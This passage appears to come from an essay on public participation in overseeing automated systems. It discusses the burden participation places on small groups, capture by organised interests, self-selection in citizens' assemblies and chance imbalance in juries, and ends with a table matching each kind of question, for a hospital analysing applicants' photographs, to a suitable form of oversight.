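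Workers have long complained of arbitrary rejections and slow payment. Turkopticon's ratings cover requesters' communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, but workers have no comparable way to find out whether a developer fixed the faults they reported. The developer could send them the results and her decision, and publish their replies.

### The burdens of participation

Real participation takes more effort, and small groups can tire of it. Suppose a city has 200 wheelchair users willing to take part, and in one year 20 agencies each want 30 of them for a 32-hour process. To fill the 600 places, each person would have to serve three times, for a total of 96 hours. Agencies can reduce the burden by paying people, sharing what they learn and consulting one standing council. Crowd workers could also do the routine checks, so that affected people can spend their time on the questions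 that only they should answer.

Organised interests can dominate a process that is open to anyone. A lender that would lose $1 million under a new rule can send a lawyer to every hearing. If the rule would save 100,000 borrowers $10 each, they have the same total at stake, but few of them would give up an evening for $10. Choosing participants by lottery makes domination harder, although the lender can still try to influence which experts the participants hear.

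A lottery doesn't remove self-selection, because most people decline the invitation. Germann reports that only 3% of those invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend, compared with 7% for one in British Columbia and 8% for one in the Netherlands. Many of those selected then failed to turn up, including almost half in the Netherlands. Assemblies often have too many men, older people and graduates. Crowd platforms have similar problems with self-selection, so recruiting ordinary people isn't enough to make either method representative.

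A small jury can also be unrepresentative by chance. If the public were evenly split on a question, a jury of 24 drawn at random would start with at least 16 members on one side about 15% of the time. A 16 to 8 split over-represents one side by nearly 17 percentage points, close to the bias that eliminated the gain in fairness in Germann's experiment. Organisers can prevent this by asking people's opinions beforehand and balancing the jury, but Germann says they rarely do.

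### Matching the oversight to the question

Most of these strengths and weaknesses matter more for some questions than for others. When a project raises several kinds of question, the order in which it answers them affects the cost. If the people with authority would reject any analysis of photographs, the hospital should find that out before paying anyone to check the tags.

| Kind of question | Example for the hospital | Suitable oversight | Reason |
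|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Do any tags demean women? | A diverse paid crowd, with automated tests | The developer can repeat the check after each update, and one sound objection is useful |
| Measuring opinion | How many applicants object to photograph analysis? | A random sample of applicants, with synthetic respondents used only to try out the wording | The estimate depends on who answers and how the question is put |
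| Settling trade-offs | How many extra mistakes are acceptable in return for faster hiring? | A mini-public, or negotiation with applicants' representatives | People need evidence, time and a chance to hear from those who would bear the cost |
| Authorising use | May the hospital analyse photographs at all? | A legislature, a regulator or representatives with a legal power to refuse | Only people with authority can give permission, and they must be able to withhold it |
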